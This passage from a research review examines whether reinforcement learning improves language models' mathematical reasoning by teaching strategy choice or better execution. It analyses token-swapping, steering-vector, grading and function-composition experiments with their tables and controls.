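3. If their top-ranked tokens are the same, the software draws a token at random from the base model's probabilities, as in ordinary sampling.
4. Both models read the lengthened text, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

The base model alone had a pass@1 of 10.00% and the trained model 19.32%. The combination reached 18.44%, although only about 4% of its tokens came from the trained model, roughly 250 per answer. The recovery rate is

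R = (A − A_base) / (A_RL − A_base),

where A is the accuracy with the intervention. Here that is 8.44 points out of 9.32, or 90.5% with unrounded scores. On MATH-500, the same rule recovered 107% of the gain for this pair of models, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B.

High recovery rates like these are close to guaranteed. If the base model also wrote its top token wherever the two models agree, instead of drawing at random, every token would be the trained model's top token. The combination would then reproduce the trained model's answer word for word, whatever training had taught it. The random draws make the match less exact, but they usually still produce the token that both models rank first. The share of tokens borrowed from the trained model, the kinds of tokens borrowed, and the results of weaker interventions are better evidence of what training changed.

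The 96% that the base model writes also depends on the 4% borrowed from the trained model, because the base model continues from text that includes the borrowed part. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248.

At 256 tries per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained model. Its lead over the trained model is probably real (the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model could be chance. Picking one of the two models at random for each whole answer, with odds set to give the same pass@1, solved 61.5%. One likely reason the combination beat the trained model is that its answers were more varied. Among 16 answers to a problem, the trained model produced an average of 3.2 different openings,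 the combination 9.7 and the base model 15.6.

### A forgotten overlap

One of the 2025 problems is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives two families of solutions, with 67 and 51 pairs. The pair (0, 0) belongs to both, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

The base model can factor the equation, but it never gave the correct answer, 117, in 16 tries, and two of its answers were 118. The combination was right 10 times. In one of those answers, the combination had just written 51 + 67 = 118. The base model's top token at that point would have started a new section heading, but the trained model's was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check itself, found the pair included in both counts and corrected the total, so it could do the check but had not started one.

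Having the trained model supply a word of doubt does not always help. In a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the answer started from the unnecessary assumption that the diagonals lie along the axes. The trained model again supplied "Wait", and the next lines included a check of whether the diagonals had to lie there, but the assumption stayed and the final answer was 959 instead of the correct 480. The trained model on its own also failed this problem all 16 times.

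### What the first word contributes

All 1,920 combined answers began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced the base model to start with "Alright" and write the rest alone. In another condition, they kept this opening and the rule for finding disagreements, but inserted the base model's own top token at each disagreement.

| Condition | pass@1 | Recovery rate | pass@16 |
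|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, free | 10.00% | | 30.00% |
| "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% | 35.00% |
| "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 17% | 35.00% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% | 36.67% |
| The trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% | 43.33% |
| RL-trained model | 19.32% | 100% | 40.00% |

In the fourth row, the only text from the trained model is "Alright". After that, the trained model determines where the base model stops sampling at random, but not what it writes. This recovered about half of the gain. Using the trained model's tokens instead added another 3.7 points.

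The effect of "Alright" may not be entirely about reasoning. In 43% of the answers, it replaced "Assistant", a chat layout label. In those cases the base model was about to continue the layout instead of solving the problem, and any sensible first word might have prevented that. In another 52%, "Alright" replaced "To". Forcing "To" on every answer would be a good control, because it also removes the label but is a word the base model often chooses without intervention.

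A recovery rate of 35% is far below what *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* found on MATH-500, which was 109% for Olmo-3-7B and 99% for Qwen3-14B. Harder problems partly explain the gap for Olmo, whose opening recovered only 49% on AIME 2024. But Qwen3-14B's opening recovered 121% on the same 30 problems, so a fixed first word can match training on hard problems too.

The strength of the trained model probably matters more. Both studies trained a version of Qwen3-4B-Base. The earlier study's version scored 75.4% on MATH-500, and an opening recovered 81% of its gain. Zhang and colleagues' version scored 84.4%, although with a different prompt, so their opening had a higher score to match. They also copied the trained model's first word instead of searching for an opening that suits the base model.

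The length limits also differ, at 8,192 and 31,744 tokens. The trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens, so the lower limit must have cut some of them off, and it could also have reduced the accuracy of the answers that began with "Alright". The lower limit is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since Olmo's opening helped at every limit from 1,000 tokens upward. Testing "Alright" on MATH-500 with the same pair of models would separate the effect of the problems from the other differences.

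### Making likely answers likelier

If reinforcement learning only made a model favor the answers that were already most likely, an experimenter could sharpen the base model's own probabilities instead of borrowing the trained model's choices. Zhang and colleagues tested this with *power sampling*, which raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Because there are too many possible answers to list, the software writes an answer in blocks and repeatedly rewrites parts of it, mostly keeping the changes that make it more probable.

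On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% of the gain for Qwen3-4B-Base and between 19% and 27% for the other two models. On AIME, it gave almost no benefit. It scored 13.75% on the 2025 problems, compared with 9.58% for ordinary sampling, but always choosing the most likely token scored 13.33% with much less computation. On the 90 problems from the other three years, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.00%.

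The method may have had technical trouble with long answers. The share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12% to 22%, and more answers ended in repetition. Still, the results count against the idea that the right choices are just the ones to which the base model gives the highest probability. In reinforcement learning, the information about which choices lead to correct answers comes from the reward.

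### Rules for "Wait"

The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, and the base model 0.3 times. This is the most visible difference between them and is easy to imitate. Zhang and colleagues wrote rules that insert such words into the base model's answers without using the trained model.

One rule forced "Wait" whenever the base model started a section heading right after a block of formulas, a place where the two models often disagree. Accuracy fell from 10.00% to 4.48%. A similar rule for "Re", as in "Re-examining the problem", gave 4.32%, and the two rules together gave 2.29%. Making "Re" more likely without forcing it gave about 8.5%, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

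A heading after a formula is often an ordinary transition, and interrupting there can derail reasoning that was going well. In the problem about pairs of whole numbers, a check was useful because two counts had just been added without checking whether they overlapped. A rule based only on headings cannot detect that kind of omission. "Wait" helped much more after planted errors, where the experimenter already knew that something was wrong, so the rule did not have to detect it.

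The rules for inserting "Wait" probably broke the text as well as acting at bad times, for instance by trapping the model in a loop. A model that merely checked its work at useless moments should still solve some easy problems, but accuracy fell to 6.25% under another rule, which inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. Once this rule had inserted "Wait", it tended to do so again, often four to ten times in one answer, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues forced "Wait" after an "Alright" opening, accuracy was 0.26%. Forcing a neutral word at the same places would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from interruption alone.

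The experiment shows that the trained model is not better because it writes "Wait" more often. Finding the places where the models differ is fairly easy. The base model's uncertainty about its next token identifies the positions where training changed the probabilities most, with an *AUROC* of about 0.95. This means that the base model is more uncertain at a randomly chosen strongly changed position than at a randomly chosen other position about 95% of the time. Knowing what to write there is harder. Even a version of power sampling that worked only at such positions scored 9.84% on the 120 problems.

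### How precise the recovery rates are

A recovery rate divides one difference by another, so its uncertainty depends on the uncertainty in three scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated that uncertainty by repeatedly drawing problems at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the rate. The 95% interval for the 90.5% rate runs from 77.0% to 108.6%. For the problems from 2022 and 2023 alone, the rate is 87.7% and the interval runs from 63.8% to 120.9%. These intervals are too wide to show whether borrowing works better on problems from some years than from others.

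Scores also vary between repeated runs of the same model. The base model scored between about 8.2% and 10.26% on the 120 problems, and the trained model between 20.4% and 23.3% on the 2025 problems. This variation has little effect on recovery rates near 100%. If the base model had scored 8.2%, the recovery rate of the full combination would have been 92%. But the rate for "Alright" would have risen from 35% to 45%. Adding the word "I" to the opening cut that rate to 17%. The safest reading is that the first word recovers a minority of the gain.

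The contribution of the later tokens is more certain. With the same opening, borrowing the later tokens added 5.2 points (interval 3.1 to 7.6). A larger run with 256 combined answers per problem gave a recovery rate of 91.7%, close to the original. But all of these figures come from one trained version of each base model, and a second training run might have produced different habits.

### Swapping tokens in both directions

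Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, had already published a similar experiment in March 2026. Their base model was Qwen2.5-32B, with two RL-trained versions called SimpleRL and DAPO. Instead of comparing top tokens, they measured how far apart the two models' probabilities were at each position, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence

JS = ½ D(p ‖ m) + ½ D(q ‖ m),

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token, m is their average, and D is the KL divergence. Where JS exceeded a threshold, they drew the token from the trained model. They also did the reverse, letting the trained model write and inserting the base model's tokens where the two differed. The percentages in parentheses are the shares of tokens that actually changed.

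| Test and trained version | Base | RL-trained | Base with borrowed tokens | RL-trained with base tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 8.2% | 25.5% | over 25% (3.9%) | under 8.3% (5.0%) |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 8.2% | 44.8% | over 44% (7.8%) | under 8.5% (10.1%) |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 5.3% | 12.7% | over 14% (1.5%) | under 4% (4.7%) |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 5.0% | 32.0% | over 33% (6.5%) | under 4.5% (9.9%) |

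The end points again follow largely from the design, since a low enough threshold would turn one model into the other. The shares are not strictly comparable either, because the researchers used thresholds from 0.03 to 0.1, depending on the setting. They also stopped the swaps after a fixed number and let the base model finish alone. The design did not guarantee that the base model would continue better after a little help, but accuracy rose steadily with the number of borrowed tokens, and even the first few helped.

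On AIME 2024, the base model needed about 280 changed tokens per answer to match DAPO, the stronger trained model, compared with 38 to match SimpleRL. Where the base and trained models clearly differed, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. The base model gave a probability below 1% to only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions.

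Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, repeated the swap on MATH-500 with four pairs of models and no random sampling. Replacing 1% to 4% of the tokens reproduced the trained models' scores exactly, which was guaranteed without random sampling. As a control, they inserted tokens picked at random from the base model's 20 most likely. This scored no better than the base model alone, and often worse. The control is too easy to beat, because the fifteenth most likely token, for example, is usually bad. The trained model typically chose the base model's second most likely token, so a fairer control would always insert that one.

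Their more informative test used the trained model's token only where the base model was uncertain, whether or not the two disagreed. This method ignores any change training made where the base model was confident, so it could have failed. The combination fully matched the trained model for one pair, came close for another, and clearly improved on the base model for the remaining two.

Akgül and colleagues then trained base models without reinforcement learning. They took a few hundred of a model's own answers to a few dozen problems, then made tokens from correct answers more likely and tokens from wrong answers less likely, but only at positions where the model was uncertain. On six mathematics tests, the resulting models matched or outperformed models trained with full reinforcement learning. A few dozen problems can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so this result supports the claim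 about choices better than the swaps do.

### A borrowed token can carry content

The main objection to all of these swaps is that a token is not always a choice of strategy. Suppose the base model works backward through the coin problem and is about to write that the pile held 5 coins before the third loss, but the trained model's top token is 6. Borrowing that token fixes the answer, but the base model chose the right strategy and the trained model did the arithmetic. The share of borrowed text is tiny, and the statistics would not distinguish this swap from a well-placed "Wait".

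Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers that the base and trained models produced together, on 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. In a problem about a game where a player may remove one or four pieces, the base model was about to write 2, and the trained model supplied 4 instead. In a geometry problem, the base model's most likely next token would have set a length to 0, and the trained model's token set it to 6.

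| Kind of replacement | Share of the 9,099 replacements |
|---|---|
| Other words, including paraphrases | 74.7% |
| Formatting of formulas | 11.8% |
| First-person pronouns | 4.8% |
| Numbers | 2.2% |
| Opening and pause words, such as "Wait" | 2.1% |
| Section headings | 2.0% |
| Punctuation | 1.9% |
| Words beginning with "Re" | 0.5% |

Numbers make up only 2.2% of the changes, and Meng and colleagues likewise found that numerals and operators dominate the positions where training changed little. But that is still about five changed numbers per answer, and one can decide the result. The many other changed words are also hard to interpret, because some are paraphrases and others may introduce a better next step that the base model would not have found.

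A borrowed token can reflect better execution, as defined here, even though it usually ranked high in the base model already. If the base model gives the correct digit a probability of 40% and the trained model gives it 95%, the digit was already a likely candidate, but the trained model does the arithmetic more reliably.

Zhang and colleagues propose a control they did not run. It would keep only the borrowed reflective words, such as "Wait", at the positions the trained model picks, and compare this with a rule that inserts the same words equally often. Since "Wait" contains no number or mathematical step, any advantage over the rule would come from timing. A simpler addition would be to block every borrowed digit and formula and measure how much of the gain remains.

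Testing the method on a case where the answer is known would also help. An experimenter could teach a model an invented arithmetic operation that its base model cannot perform, then borrow the trained model's tokens in the same way. If the recovery rate is again about 90%, a high rate is not evidence that training changed the model's choices rather than adding a skill.

### Steering the base model from inside

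In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, first released in October 2025, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) avoided borrowing content by changing the base model's internal activity instead of borrowing words. While a model reads text, each layer represents the current position as a long list of numbers. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to this list can push the model toward a certain kind of text.

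The researchers used a small network to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, based on the model's internal activity. For each kind, they trained one steering vector for the base model. During a test, the two models read the same text. Where their top tokens differed, the reasoning model's activity determined which kind of step should come next, and the software added the matching vector to the base model. The base model then wrote the next token.

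The experiment used nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models, called ORZ, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Four others, called R1-Distill, learned by imitating solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The ninth, QwQ-32B, learned from written solutions first and then through reinforcement learning. The scores are from MATH-500.

| Reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model alone | Recovery rate |
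|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

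The models trained by reinforcement learning had an average recovery rate of about 76% across three mathematics tests. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for the models trained on written solutions, but this matches their results only if QwQ-32B is included, and the average without it is 8.5%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while imitating another model's solutions teaches it new steps.

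The controls support the first half of this conclusion. For ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, the full method recovered about 77% of the gain on two of the tests. Choosing the kind of step at random lowered this to 20–28%, and replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than with no steering. When the researchers steered at random positions instead of disagreements, the smaller model lost all of its gain and the larger one kept 28%. So both the kind of step and its timing matter, which fits the failure of the fixed rules for "Wait".

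A set of 15 vectors cannot contain the number 6 for one particular problem, so the objection to borrowed tokens mostly does not apply to this design. But a vector could still carry a general habit that the base model lacked, much as fine-tuning on examples can, because the researchers trained the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next tokens. The results for larger models were also weaker than the average suggests. On MATH-500, steering left about half of the gain unexplained for ORZ-7B and 40% for ORZ-32B.

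The contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation is clearest at 32 billion parameters, where ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-32B share the same base model and improve on it by similar amounts. Steering recovered 20.7 points of ORZ-32B's gain and 5.4 points of R1-Distill-32B's. The lower figure may not mean that imitation taught new skills, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect limitations in their vectors. Meng and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on written solutions changed its probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did. A handful of vectors may reproduce a few changes better than they reproduce many, whether those changes are new skills or only a new style.

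## Grading strategy and execution separately

Borrowed tokens and steering vectors change what the model writes, so the experimenter has to ask how much the intervention itself contributed. Another approach is to grade the model's finished solutions without intervening. A grader sorts each solution as wrong strategy, right strategy badly executed, or correct. Comparing these groups before and after reinforcement learning should show whether the model's choice of strategy or its execution improved. Studies that made this comparison reached different conclusions.

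### A grade for the plan and a grade for the execution

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, used reinforcement learning on MATH problems to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They tested the models on MATH-500, with 64 answers per problem. GPT-4.1-mini summarized the reference solution to each problem as a few steps without calculations, then graded each answer against them. The *plan grade* is the share of answers that attempted those steps, and the *execution grade* is the share of those answers that carried them out without serious errors.

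Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems, while execution improved steeply with model size. Reinforcement learning raised the execution grade at every size and had less effect on the plan grade. It reduced elementary mistakes and contradictions, such as giving an equilateral triangle six sides, but hardly reduced factual errors in high-school mathematics. The researchers also trained separate models on each of seven branches of mathematics. The gains were about the same on problems from the training branch as on problems from other branches, which suggests that the models had learned little new mathematics.

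Training mostly helped on problems that the model already solved some of the time. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the largest gains on the test set were about 35 percentage points, on problems it had solved in about 60% of attempts before training. The trained model solved no test problems that had been out of reach before, and only two such problems in a subset of the training set. Qin and colleagues call this limit a *coverage wall* and attribute it to weak planning. But a model can also fail all 64 attempts at a problem by finding the right plan each time and making a mistake in carrying it out. Grading the plans for the unsolved problems alone would distinguish these explanations.

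Part of the gain in execution may come from less random output. *Temperature* controls how random the sampling is, and at zero the model always picks its most likely token. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse on easy problems at high temperatures, but after training its success rate hardly depended on temperature. Qin and colleagues graded plans and execution at a temperature of 1, near the top of the range they tested (0 to 1.2). At a lower temperature, the untrained model would probably have made fewer slips, so the gain from training would have looked smaller.

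Some of the gain may also come from wording. On one problem, the model's chance of success depended heavily on whether it wrote "unit" or "block", which meant the same thing there. If training makes the more successful word more common, the execution grade rises, even though the model has only changed which of its own continuations it picks. In the experiments with "Okay" and "Alright", the same kind of change would count as a better choice.

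### What the grader marked wrong

Qin and colleagues report that the grader's decisions closely matched human judgment, but at least five of the ten randomly chosen failures they published are doubtful.

| Problem | What the model did | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Solve an equation with fractions | Tried a value for the root instead of expanding | Wrong plan |
| Find the volume of a region defined by distances to planes | Looked for the right shape but used a wrong distance formula | Wrong plan |
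| Find the last nonzero decimal digit of 137/500 | Gave the correct answer with a confused explanation | Failed execution |
| Identify a conic section | Gave the correct answer with some inaccurate remarks | Failed execution |
| Rewrite an expression with square roots | Gave the correct answer after a faulty rearrangement | Failed execution |

Trying values can be a reasonable way to find a root, but the reference solution used a different method. Qin and colleagues argue that most high-school problems have only one approach. Harder problems more often have several, so a grader with a single reference would mark more good strategies as wrong.

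The mistake with the distance formula is one of execution, and the grader's instructions were to ignore mathematical errors when judging the plan. The paper describes failed execution as an error that leads to a wrong answer, and by that definition the last three answers should have passed. If reinforcement learning also makes explanations tidier, this grader would report better execution even where the answers were already correct.

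Researchers can instead grade a plan by its results. *From Outcomes to Strategies* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) does this with a measure close to the executability U from the hint experiments, which is the chance that a given model succeeds with a given strategy. An unusual method gets full credit if it works, but a sound plan gets a low grade if the model can't carry it out, so the grade also depends on execution. This makes the measure more useful for choosing plans for a particular model than for finding out whether a bad plan caused a failure.

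Another weakness of the execution grade is that it covers only answers with the right plan. In a hypothetical example, a model has the right plan in 80 of 100 answers and executes 48 of them correctly, for an execution grade of 60%. After training, it also finds the right plan in ten more answers, on harder problems, and executes two of them correctly. Its execution grade falls to 50 out of 90, or 56%, although it executes nothing worse than before. The grade also doesn't measure whether the model could have executed the right plan when it chose a wrong one. To test this, the experimenter has to supply the plan, as in the experiments with hints.

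Finally, MATH-500 leaves little room for better planning. If a model has the right plan 90% of the time and executes it correctly 55% of the time, its accuracy is about 50%. Perfect planning would raise this by only 5 or 6 points, while perfect execution would raise it by 40. On a test like this, execution will almost always appear to improve more. The result is good evidence about high-school problems and models of this size, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning cannot improve the choice of strategy.

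### A model that knows two strategies

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) avoided the problem of judging plans by teaching a model its strategies. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic with only the numbers 0 to 10. After 10 the count starts again at 0, so 7 + 10 is 6 instead of 17. Each problem also replaces the numbers with arbitrary symbols, such as "e10" for 7, which the model has to translate.

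In an *evaluation problem*, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and has to find the result. Suppose the start is 7 and the operations are to add 3, add 10 and multiply by 4. *Forward reasoning* carries them out in order:

- 7 + 3 = 10
- 10 + 10 = 20, which becomes 9
- 9 × 4 = 36, which becomes 3

In an *inversion problem*, the model gets the operations and the result and has to find the starting number. If the same three operations give 3, *backward reasoning* starts from 3 and undoes them from last to first. To undo multiplying by 4, the model multiplies by 3, because 4 × 3 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11.

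- 3 × 3 = 9
- 9 − 10 = −1, which becomes 10
- 10 − 3 = 7

Both strategies can solve both kinds of problem, but each is awkward on one kind. To solve the inversion problem by forward reasoning, the model has to call the starting value x, carry it through every operation to get 4x + 8, and then solve 4x + 8 = 3.

The researchers fine-tuned one model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions, and one on an even mix of the two, chosen without regard to which strategy suited the problem. On new problems with two to five operations, the same length as those used in fine-tuning, all three models were right about 80% of the time. The forward model solved nearly all evaluation problems and 60% to 65% of inversion problems, and the backward model showed the reverse pattern. The mixed model reached the same average by picking a strategy at random.

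The models then went through reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations. The mixed model's accuracy rose to at least 95%, while the forward model's leveled off near 60% and the backward model's near 50%. These scores are for the longer problems, so they did not start from the 80%. The next table also gives accuracy only on the longer problems, even for models whose reinforcement learning used only short ones.

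| Strategies taught | Reinforcement learning | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | None | 97.1% | 10.7% | 57.0% |
| Forward | Short problems | 91.7% | 9.3% | 48.0% |
| Forward | Long problems | 99.3% | 11.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward | None | 11.9% | 38.9% | 24.5% |
| Backward | Short problems | 10.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% |
| Backward | Long problems | 11.6% | 96.0% | 50.8% |
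| Both | None | 64.3% | 27.1% | 47.0% |
| Both | Short problems | 91.5% | 32.2% | 60.0% |
| Both | Long problems | 97.1% | 94.1% | 95.7% |

Random guessing among 11 numbers is right 9% of the time, so a score of 9% to 12% means the model could hardly use the unsuitable strategy on long problems. Even with reinforcement learning, the forward model never discovered backward reasoning, although it would have earned many more rewards with it.

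The backward model improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems. It knew only one strategy, so this gain is better execution. The mixed model after training on short problems shows nearly the opposite. Its accuracy on evaluation problems rose from 64.3% to 91.5%, while the same training helped neither of the other models. It had learned to use forward reasoning on evaluation problems, but was no better at carrying out either strategy. (The overall scores in the rows for short problems imply a somewhat different mix of test problems, so the separate columns are safer to compare.)

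### How much of the gain was selection

The single-strategy models serve as no-choice conditions, and their scores let one estimate what the mixed model would achieve with better choices alone or better execution alone. For example, a model that picks a strategy at random before reinforcement learning should solve (97.1 + 11.9) ÷ 2 = 54.5% of the evaluation problems. Combining both kinds of problem gives these estimates:

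| | Execution before reinforcement learning | Execution after it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy picked at random | 41% | 55% |
| Better strategy always picked | 70% | 98% |

The actual mixed model went from 47.0% to 95.7%, so the estimates are roughly right. Better choices add 29 points with the old execution and 43 with the new. Better execution adds 14 points with random choices and 28 with the best ones. The exact shares depend on which change comes first, but better choices contribute more either way. This agrees with Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who used a simple program to identify the strategy in each answer. They found that the model learned to match strategies to problems within about 40 training steps, while execution kept improving long afterward.

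When 75% or 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, the share of forward solutions rose to about the same level. The model was using forward reasoning where it worked best, but someone who counted only strategies might have concluded that training had simply strengthened a habit. If the training problems reward checking and backtracking, the growth of those behaviors during reinforcement learning may also reflect the model using them where they work best.

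### Combining two known functions

A model may also know how to do two things and still fail to do one after the other. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change a piece of text, under meaningless names such as "func_16". One removes repeated neighboring letters and another removes vowels, so applying them in that order turns "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then into "ths". The model first practiced each function only by itself, then went through reinforcement learning without seeing the definitions again.

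After training on single functions, the model solved about 90% of problems with one function, but fewer than 25% with two and almost none with three. When the training included pairs of functions, accuracy was about 30% on problems with three functions, instead of 5%, and 15% on problems with four, instead of 1%. The test functions had not appeared in the reinforcement learning, so the model had not memorized particular pairs.

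Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to two-function problems helped much less than reinforcement learning on two-function problems. The fine-tuned model solved 15% of problems with two functions and at most 2.6% with three, while the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 64% and 27%.

Yuan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the failures on problems with three functions. Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, more than half of the answers ignored the combination, for instance by stopping after one function, and more than a third misread how the functions fit together. After the training, no answers ignored the combination and 28.1% were correct. Another 55% failed because of a mistake in applying a single function, which accounted for most of the remaining failures. By this grading, the model had learned to use the right strategy, and its main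 difficulty was now executing it.

"Selection" is an awkward name for the change because the model had hardly ever used the right strategy on these problems, and "execution" does not fit well either because the model could already apply the functions one at a time. Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill, noting that with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points on a single try to about 25 points with 1,024 tries. If training had only made existing solutions more common, the lead should have shrunk with more tries, as it did on the easy problems.

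That is good evidence that complete solutions were very rare before training, but a change in one repeated choice could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model applies each function correctly 90% of the time, but after each one goes on to the next only 5% of the time. With five functions it has to go on four times, so it succeeds in about 4 tries in a million, and a set of 1,000 tries will almost always include no successes. If training raises the chance of going on to 95% and changes nothing else, the model will solve 48% of these problems on the first try. Whether it has learned a new skill or a new habit depends on whether "apply all the functions in order" counts as one strategy or as a series of small choices.

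The first stage of training may have created the problem, because it used about 116,000 solutions that each applied one function and stopped. An experimenter could test this by writing the result of the first function into the model's answer, followed by "Now apply func_2 to this". If the model then finished correctly, it already had the skill and lacked only the habit of continuing.

The new behavior carried over to another task. Yuan and colleagues taught a model both the text functions and the basic steps of Countdown, then applied reinforcement learning only to the text functions. Accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers rose from 17% to 35% when this training included pairs of functions, but only to 20% when it did not. A model that had never learned the basic steps of Countdown failed completely. The model seems to have learned something general about combining steps, but it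 still needed to know the steps themselves.

### When no complete solution appears

Other experiments found no such benefit. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found strong performance on each, but little success on problems that required combining two. Yuan and colleagues suspect this happened because the training never rewarded combining skills, which matches their own result with single functions.

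The conflicting result from Krishnamurthy and colleagues is harder to explain, because they did reward combinations. They chained three to five short problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Reinforcement learning helped only if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, even though the model could solve the separate parts without that training.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a likely explanation. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 82134 becomes 12134 (8 + 3 = 11). All three learned each operation almost perfectly, but on 150 problems that mixed the two, none found a correct solution in 64 tries. Some versions of the models also saw 100 or 300 solved examples of mixed problems before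 reinforcement learning. The table gives pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning.

| Mixed examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 47.6% | 0%, then 0% |
| 100 | 6.4%, then 45.2% | 54.8%, then 97.9% | 4.6%, then 31.1% |
| 300 | 75.1%, then 98.8% | 96.0%, then 98.9% | 19.2%, then 86.8% |

Gemma, the exception in the first row, had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries before training. That apparently gave reinforcement learning enough successes to reward.

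Yuan and colleagues trained on only two functions at a time and used only problems where some of the model's 16 answers were right and others wrong, so their model always had a correct answer to learn from. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three parts, which their model may never have solved except by guessing. Both results are consistent with a model that knows the parts but learns to combine them only if it sometimes combines them correctly by chance.

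Qu also found that testing the parts separately can miss a skill that a model shows only in the setting where it learned it. Some models practiced adding 3 only within 300 mixed examples. They scored 0% or 1% when asked to do it alone, but some of their complete solutions used it correctly. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy on mixed problems from below 1% to between 17% and 40%.

### New steps made from old ones

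Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, object that Yuan and colleagues started from Llama, a large pretrained model. Its training text included code with functions inside other functions, so it may already have been able to combine functions before the experiment. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore trained a small model from scratch, using only rules for rewriting strings of letters. For example, the rules might allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a". The model can then shorten "bae" to "bc" and "bc" to "a".

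During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to write out every step on the harder problems. The model began to take shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a", a step that never appeared in its earlier training data. A program checked every step against the rules, so the researchers could tell valid shortcuts from lucky errors. On the two hardest groups of problems, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each, while the trained model solved some problems from these groups within 16 tries.

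The same thing happened with Qwen3-4B, which had learned to simplify logical circuits by removing one part at a time. Through reinforcement learning, it developed valid shortcuts for circuits too long to simplify step by step. Neither the demonstrations nor the training problems had required one kind of shortcut, which the model used correctly on 7 of 9 test circuits.

These shortcuts are the clearest case of a new strategy in this group of studies, although each one only merges steps the model had already learned. The length limit created an incentive to find them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' forward model also had an incentive to find a new strategy, but it did not find backward reasoning, which does not result from merging forward steps. The string model developed many shortcuts only if its original training data often contained several reductions in a row. It developed few when reductions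 were just as common but more scattered.

### Why the conclusions differ

Better strategy selection can explain a large gain only if the starting model has several strategies, their success rates differ from problem to problem, and the model does not already choose well. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' mixed model met all three conditions. According to Qin and colleagues, most MATH-500 problems have a single approach and even a small model usually finds it, so better selection could improve little there.

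Their starting models had also been trained to follow instructions, and that training may already have taught them to begin a careful solution without an opening such as "Okay". A study that starts from the base model might find more selection on the same problems.

Gains in execution depend on how hard the training problems are for the model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' backward model could already solve nearly all short inversion problems, so training on them didn't help it solve longer ones. It solved long problems 39% of the time, which gave it both successes and failures to learn from. Qin and colleagues similarly found the largest gains on problems of medium difficulty. If the problems are so hard that the model never solves them, as with two of Qu's models, neither selection nor execution improves.

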